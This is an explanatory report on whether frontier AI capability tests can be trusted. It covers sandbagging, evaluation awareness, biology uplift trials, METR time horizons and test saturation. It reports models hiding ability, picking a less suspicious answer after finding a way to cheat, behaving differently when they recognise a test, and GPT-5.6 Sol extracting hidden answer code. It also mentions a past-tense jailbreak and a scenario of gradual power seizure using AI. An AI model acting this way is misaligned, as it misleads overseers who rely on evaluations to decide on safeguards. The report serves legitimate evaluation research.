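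In this experiment, people ordered the models to sandbag. Evidence about what models do unprompted is more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a check of 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from hacking tests. An AI grader found no significant signs of sandbagging in any transcript. The one strange transcript had degenerated into gibberish. However, Anthropic calls the check lightweight, and it relied on reading transcripts, which had worked badly for the testers in Taylor and colleagues' contest. The result suggests that frequent and obvious sandbagging is unlikely, but the check could easily have missed a well-hidden case.

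Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a related case from an actual model. In one task, the model found a way to cheat, considered several answers and submitted one that looked less suspicious. Its stated reason was to avoid suspicion of cheating, and it did not mention wanting to appear less capable. Still, it chose its answer based on how the answer would look to a grader, which is part of what strategic sandbagging would require.

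Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model was completely wrong about what the evaluators were measuring in about 70 per cent of the samples where it tried to work out how to satisfy them. Testers can't count on models continuing to make this mistake as they improve.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

A model that can recognise a test could in principle behave differently in it, so researchers now measure this ability, known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic,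 OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well the models can recognise a test when prompted, and perhaps not how often they think about it unprompted. The method also depends on honest answers, which a sandbagging model might not give. Using the same question wording for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so researchers can underestimate a model's awareness, just as they can its other abilities.

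Models often say, without prompting, that they might be in a test. In Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage, OpenAI reports, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Because of this high awareness, and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

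Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its apparent improvement. Anthropic suspected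 that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent, and that the model did not intend to deceive. For a later model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use but that the effects on behaviour were modest.

OpenAI found something similar when it replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of them and Sol in 2.8 per cent, and Astra produced 53 per cent fewer serious misbehaviours than Sol. In tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Voiced awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, but Astra may have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so, which this comparison cannot detect.

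A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulated hacking tasks, but it often considered the possibility that its environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are simulated, the tests overstate the danger. But AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

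These effects are clearest for propensities. For abilities, a model's awareness that it is being tested is mainly a problem if the model also has some reason to hold back. There is little evidence that current models hold back on their own, but testers would have difficulty noticing if they started to.

### Margins, further training and looking inside

One response is to leave a safety margin by treating the model as more capable than it appeared. OpenAI does this when it counts refusals as correct answers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but held this view "with some uncertainty". It kept the same biological safeguards as before for the public version.

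A margin works if it is larger than the amount by which testers have underestimated the model. Past improvements in tools give developers some idea of how large to make it, but a jump from 5 to 71 per cent would exceed most margins. A margin also has to be measured from a stated level, and thezvi complains that Anthropic didn't say what biology results would have put Mythos 5.2 over its next threshold. Margins are therefore most useful against ordinary under-elicitation in areas where testers have a long record. They protect much less against deliberate sandbagging, since a model that controls its own score could lower it by any amount.

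Further training works better against sandbagging. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training on one correct example of the right task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Some honest models improved too, so the method was poor at identifying sandbaggers, but that matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. If a little training brings out a dangerous ability, someone who stole the model's parameters could probably bring it out too. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

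Training requires correct answers for the ability testers are worried about, because examples from other tasks did not work. Barnett and Thiergart observe that nobody has such answers for undiscovered kinds of attack or for tasks beyond human ability. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. Training can therefore restore a good deal of confidence about known dangers, such as laboratory skills or familiar software flaws, but very little about new ones.

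The remaining option is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. In the contest, simple statistical detectors correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. They also raised false alarms about models that behaved oddly but were not sandbagging, and the testers found it hard to know when to trust the detectors.

Anthropic has since used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. It applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one, the model had a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The translations described the conversation as a scored exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, they suggested that the model thought its surroundings were fake and then did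 something unauthorised anyway. Anthropic did not consider any of this a sign of significant misalignment.

Findings like these can help testers decide whether to trust a particular result, even when a model's written reasoning reveals nothing. They can't set an upper bound on what a model can do, because researchers still can't read a full list of abilities from its parameters. Most outsiders can't even try, because they have no access to the internals of the leading closed models, as Li and colleagues note.

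## Do the tests cover the dangers that matter?

Even if testers could draw out everything a model can do on a given test, they would still have to choose which tests to run, and critics think they choose too narrowly. Developers mostly test for dangers they already have in mind, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Some harms arise from many AI systems and institutions together, so no test of a single model would reveal them. A test may also fail to measure the ability it is named after, or may poorly predict what happens once people use the model.

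### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. The gap comes partly from badly designed tests. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly through a shortcut, without having the skill being tested.

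A well-designed test can also mislead if it leaves out something about how people use the model. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

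High scores can also overstate how much a model helps people. In another study that the report covers, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. Coding models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is out of date. But the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to measure a model's effect on people's work instead of asking them about it.

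A safety margin is a poor remedy for the evaluation gap, because the gap can run in either direction.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

The gap is easiest to see in biology, because researchers have compared models' test scores with what people achieve in a laboratory. Developers want to know whether somebody who couldn't make a biological weapon alone could make one with a model's help, but their quick tests mostly put questions to the model itself. The widely used Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

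As long as models did worse than experts on such questions, developers could argue that the risk was low. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it could no longer make a strong case for this, because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. But it did not think that passing them made a strong case for high risk either, and called this a "zone of ambiguity". The research group Epoch AI came to a similar view after reviewing eight developers' biology tests. It found that models had rapidly come to score too high on all the publicly described tests for their limits to be measured, and that it was unclear what this implied about weapons.

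Harder test questions help to some extent. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information, but that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. Models are therefore improving in the areas that worry biosecurity specialists most, although the link between those tasks and an actual attack is still theoretical.

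An uplift study tests the link more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Three notable ones appeared between December 2025 and February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on hard biology problems at a computer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices do experiments in a laboratory.

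| Task | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology problems at a computer | 57 novices | Several AI models, or the internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Making bacteria produce a precursor of insulin | 10 novices | One AI model and the internet, or the internet only | First attempt: 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Three core tasks in building a virus | 153 novices | Several AI models and the internet, or the internet only | 4 of 77 completed all three with AI, 5 of 76 without |

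AI made a large difference on tasks done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues let novices consult several models and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The novices beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90 per cent of the novices said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

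The laboratory results are much less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran what they describe as a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to AI about one time in four. While the researchers were designing the study, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A written test could easily miss this kind of mistake.

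Hong and colleagues' trial was far larger. The research group Active Site ran it in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance and had to find out which materials to use. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the lack of a significant effect surprised most specialists and expert forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

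They had some reason to, but the headline result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Partial progress is more informative. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate, and 68.8 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably give novices a modest benefit, and are unlikely to give them a very large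 one.

### Why did the novices fail?

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the AI group did badly. Many people attributed the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily supply. If they are right, better models might not help novices much more.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them before starting the lab work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (about 21 per cent) went on to succeed, which suggested that they lacked skill at the bench. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong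 ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent.

Choosing the pieces is desk work that a good model should do well, but the conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice. Nobody can know how many of the participants with the wrong pieces would have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, the trial probably measured the errors of particular models as well as the inexperience of their users, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of those errors. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is itself a weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

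All three studies also concern novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests that the first person to commit an attack with AI's help would more likely be someone who could almost have done it without AI. METR's post calls for trials with teams of experts, but these would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, it isn't obvious how to score original research, and the work itself could be dangerous.

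Even a reliable laboratory result would not be enough to estimate risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of Active Site's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it's a reasonable reminder that an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

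Quick tests could become better at predicting laboratory results. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune markers that researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will work. A few large trials would show which test scores correlate with real help in the laboratory, and developers could then run those tests on every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues' work is a step towards this, because a mistake that ruined many experiments can become a test question. Researchers would have to repeat the trials as models and users change, and each trial takes months. Until they have done more of this work, a high score on a biology test is a good reason to take precautions, even though it gives a poor estimate of the danger.

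### Dangers that nobody has listed

Better biology tests would still cover only biology. Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption, that the developer has considered every route to serious harm, is especially hard to defend for a model that can do almost any kind of office work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for doing so are immature. A list that was complete at release could also become incomplete once people connect the model to new tools, even if the model itself does not change.

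Some of what tests leave out looks obvious afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed a model's safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Nobody could test for this until someone had thought of trying it.

OpenAI has begun to look for dangers it can't name in advance. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test in which a model invents methods for prediction problems in biology. The methods are graded for novelty separately from accuracy. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". In another exploratory test, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses each experiment will support.

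Tests of general ability like these might catch dangers that a list of weapons would miss. METR notes in its post that scores in different fields tend to rise together, so a jump in general scientific ability is a reason to look for new dangers in every field. But such a jump is little help in deciding what to do next, because nobody can build a filter for requests they haven't imagined.

### Harms that come from many systems together

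A developer normally tests its own model, but users can combine several. For example, a user might check one company's answer against another's, or try a second model when the first refuses a request. Zhang and colleagues let participants move between models partly for this reason. Other testers could do the same, though it would make their experiments more complicated.

Other harms can occur without misuse. Bengio and colleagues use a separate class, systemic risks, for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. In the evidence up to December 2025, they found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations such as writing. Testing how well a model writes can't show how many trainees publishers will hire next year, because that depends on prices, competitors and the publishers'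 decisions.

Harm can arise even when every model does its job properly. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide when to sell its investments, and the model does well in every test. If all the large banks use the same model, they may all sell at once and cause a crash. Testing the model would not reveal this danger, because it comes from how many banks use the model.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the general argument that nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, because the two emails may be word for word the same, and the harmful part is often a link or attachment that the model never receives. Whether the email is safe depends on who sends it, to whom,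 and what protection the recipient has. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as the filters and browser warnings that already exist for fraudulent email. They also want testers to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it, which is what uplift studies attempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about safety, but a capability evaluation doesn't have to measure safety. Whether a model with certain tools can break into a certain practice network depends on the model and the tools, not on what anyone intends to do with them. Their argument undermines the step from "the tests found nothing alarming" to "the model is safe to release", but an alarming result is still valuable. They recommend that testers concentrate on early warning, so that other people have time to improve their defences. Their example is also a favourable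 one for outside defences, because an email filter can stop a fraud at the last moment, while there are few comparable barriers between a released pathogen and its victims.

### What narrow tests are good for

Defenders of the tests can reply that the tests are narrow on purpose. Societies usually discover slow harms by living through their early stages. If AI starts to eliminate jobs, the losses will appear in employment statistics, and a government that chooses the wrong remedy can try another. An engineered pandemic might allow no second attempt. SecureBio points out that waiting for an actual attack would settle the argument about risk, but only through catastrophic harm. It makes sense to concentrate scarce testing effort on the few harms that are sudden and irreversible, and to use labour statistics, incident reports and competition law for the others.

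By the same reasoning, an imperfect test is more useful than it seems. If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, they are worth buying when the chance of that disaster without them is more than 0.1 per cent. A developer does not need to know whether a high biology score means a risk of 1 per cent or 10 per cent, because the safeguards are worth buying either way. Anthropic acted on this principle when it added safeguards to models that it could not clearly place above or below a threshold.

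Ambiguous evidence is much less useful for persuading others. Anthropic gives its own uncertainty as one reason its thresholds produced so little agreement. A more drastic measure, such as a long pause, requires a higher probability of disaster to justify it, so the difference between 1 and 10 per cent may determine whether it is justified. The poor validity of current tests is a serious obstacle to such decisions, and a developer can't remove it by being cautious.

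The division between sudden, irreversible harms and slow, correctable ones also leaves out a lasting seizure of power, which could be slow and irreversible. A government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems over several years, through steps that are each legal and look easy to reverse, until nobody is left who could refuse an order. Tests could show that the models were able to do the work, but not whose orders they would follow or whether a court could still intervene. The criticism that tests are too narrow is almost entirely right about this danger. To notice it in time, people would need to know who has access to the strongest models, what they use them for and who can overrule them.

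## Can the tests keep up with the models?

Even a well-chosen test goes out of date. Testers need some tasks that the newest model fails to find the limits of its abilities. Models now improve so quickly that they may complete a test's hardest tasks within about a year of its publication, and a replacement takes months to build. The best-documented case is the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI model can complete. People use it mainly to judge how close models are to handling long projects alone, including research to improve AI, rather than to test for any particular weapon.

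### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, and averages the successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

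*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, this comes to about 1.2 hours. A model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks may therefore be fairly reliable only on tasks of about an hour or less.

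*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. With the new collection, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old collection gave 165 days for the period since 2023, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks.

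Critics have disputed almost every part of this measurement. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which could make recent growth look faster than it was.

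The trend has nevertheless held up better than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, whereas a systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also affect the trend. METR's measurements are therefore decent evidence about the pace of progress but much weaker evidence about what a particular model can do, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

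### When models finish the hardest tasks

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer measures their limits. METR's test began to saturate in early 2026, and the estimates quickly became less precise. The table gives METR's estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first three come from the early 2026 update. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

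| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |

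Failures on long tasks hold the estimate down. If a model completed every task, the formula would fit the results better and better as *h* increased, so the data could rule out a short horizon but not an extremely long one. Opus 4.6 came close, reliably completing all but about a dozen tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR then couldn't tell how much better the model was than its predecessors, or whether progress had really accelerated.

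The formula shows how little evidence was left. With *β* at 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon completes 60 per cent. If METR has 12 such tasks, the first model completes six and the second about seven, so one lucky success could double the estimated horizon.

Choices about how to estimate a model's horizon hardly mattered for weaker models but now matter a lot. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and when a researcher at METR left them out, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and the researcher suspected that the model was good at the kind of problem found in several of them. The researcher also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated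 horizon fell to nine hours because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply. The researcher considers the mix of tasks a bigger source of error than any of these choices, and no task in the collection was longer than 30 hours.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Any precise figure above that level, and any interval around it, mostly reflects the shape of the curve.

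Cheating made the next major measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. If METR counts such attempts as failures, as it usually does, Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. If it excludes them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

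On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. The models did worse than people on one of the new tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks therefore once again give testers some of the failures they need, but in areas where success is harder to define.

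### What a harder test costs

The obvious response to saturation is to write longer tasks. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two human attempts at each. The attempts alone would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for ten specialists. At an illustrative $300 an hour, that is $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks, checking them for loopholes and paying for failed attempts.

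METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long its longest tasks take. It had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The METR researcher who examined the curve calculates that 80 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take a person four hours or 64.

Models keep improving while a new test is being built. The table shows how many times longer the leading models' horizon would be when the test was ready, at each of METR's three doubling times.

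| Time spent building the test | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |

Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 32-hour one takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at the middle rate and four at the fastest. If METR had started writing 32-hour tasks when Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026 and finished in August, the best models might already have been completing half of them. Longer tasks would have kept the test useful for longer, but the cost of timing people rises in proportion to the length of the task. Each time the horizon doubles, the next test costs about twice as much to calibrate, and testers have no more time to build it.

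Running the finished test adds more delay. METR runs each task six times, checks the results for cheating and often has to restart failed runs, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. This is short compared with the months needed to build the test, but it also takes up some of the time developers need to install safeguards.

### The survey of 16 researchers

Anthropic ran into saturation in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models fell short, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of these tests, so they could not show whether it fell short too. The company instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model met the threshold, and they said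 it did not.

Asking the researchers was a reasonable way to decide, because they knew what the job involved and what the model was like to work with. A person can also notice weaknesses that an automated test would miss, such as poor judgment about what to try next. Their answer was probably right. But they were a small group of employees, a different answer could have been very inconvenient for their employer, and nobody outside the company could repeat the survey to check the result.

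People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, like the programmers who wrongly thought it had sped them up. Anthropic's staff may have a similar problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in a METR investigation published in November 2026, employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since a company's progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, but the gap is still a reason to distrust the self-reports. Both mistakes, if they are mistakes, would exaggerate what AI can do, which makes the researchers' "no" in February somewhat more believable but would make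 a future "yes" harder to interpret.

A survey also can't give much warning. Colleagues can say whether a model could replace a junior researcher today, but if it can't, they have no scale for measuring how close it is.

### Tests without a top score

Some proposed replacements have no maximum score. One is to give models problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath has a section of open problems, and First Proof collects unsolved problems from mathematical research and gives them to several AI systems. A model can't have memorised the answers, and testers don't have to pay people to do the problems to get a time for comparison. Each problem works only once, because its solution may be in later models' training data, but testers can give a new batch to all the leading models on the same day.

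Unsolved problems are good for tracking progress at the top of a field, but a model's failure to solve them offers very little reassurance, since almost every human expert would fail too. A model that can't prove a famous conjecture might still be able to do most of the everyday work of an AI laboratory, or help someone carry out an attack that requires no new discovery.

Comparing models with experts would be more informative. Testers could give both the same open-ended AI research tasks and let them design experiments, have the same coding agent run them, and draw conclusions. The test would then measure research judgment separately from programming skill.

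Such a test could reassure people as long as the models lost, because a system with worse research judgment than a developer's staff would be unlikely to replace them. If a model won, the test could still measure how fast its lead was growing, but it would no longer provide that reassurance. A win also would not show that the model could run a laboratory, which involves much more than choosing experiments.

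In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Keeping the task fixed avoids one problem with uplift studies, which is that people with better AI may choose different work. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes a problem that is harder to avoid. Many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time taken on any one task is no longer a good measure of their output. The fixed-task pilot compared two models on a single task, so it can help track progress but can't show that a model is below a threshold.

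Companies can also record how often their own researchers get useful work from a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By rough interpolation, the October figures imply that agents succeed half the time on real research tasks of about two hours. This 50 per cent horizon is far shorter than the one the leading models achieve on METR's tasks.

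In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap at higher reliability. He calculates that AI completes 80 per cent of real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that the benchmarks badly exaggerate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

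Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure the tasks. Newcomers take much longer on METR's tasks than people who already know the code, and Naam reports estimates that this alone could account for a factor of up to ten. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is. His conclusion about the pace of improvement is less secure, because researchers may give better models harder and vaguer assignments, which would hide some of the improvement.

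Of the replacements, records of everyday use come closest to reassuring us about AI research. The researchers want the model to succeed and give it good tools, and their work is what the threshold describes. If agents still fail at most half-day tasks under these conditions, they are unlikely to be able to run the laboratory alone. But a company can collect these records only after it starts using the model, and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November investigation, on the grounds that competitors could have used it.

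### Forecasting the next model

A good forecast would let testers prepare for a model before it exists. The simplest method is to extend the trend. For example, Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. For models to complete a month of human work, about 167 hours, that horizon would have to double 3.8 times. This would take 11 months at the fastest of METR's three rates, 16 months at the middle rate and about two years at the slowest. The starting point is just as uncertain. At the middle rate, the wait would be 22 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, and less than six months if it was 66.

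Even people who know the data well have underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who later joined METR made predictions for the whole year. By the following month, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). One of the time horizon's designers, writing for METR, thinks the original study did well to estimate the long-run trend, which pointed to one-month tasks in 2030. But the designer warns against speculating about what a horizon of months or years would mean, because the test's tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length involve working with other people.

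Testers have already begun to use trends in place of measurements. After failing to get a usable measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That was reasonable for an ordinary new model, but this approach would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend, which is the kind testers most need to catch.

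Developers could instead test a series of smaller models and predict what a larger one will do. This has worked in small language models when researchers already understood the mechanism that precedes an ability. For a new frontier model, the prediction must also account for any improvements in data, training methods and tools between the small models and the large one. A forecast might reassure a developer if it puts the danger several doublings away, because it could then be quite wrong without causing harm. When the predicted ability is close to a threshold, the forecast is mainly useful for deciding which tests to build next.

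### Could AI write the tests?

If AI could design good tests, testers could replace old ones much faster. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. But the models are improving. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

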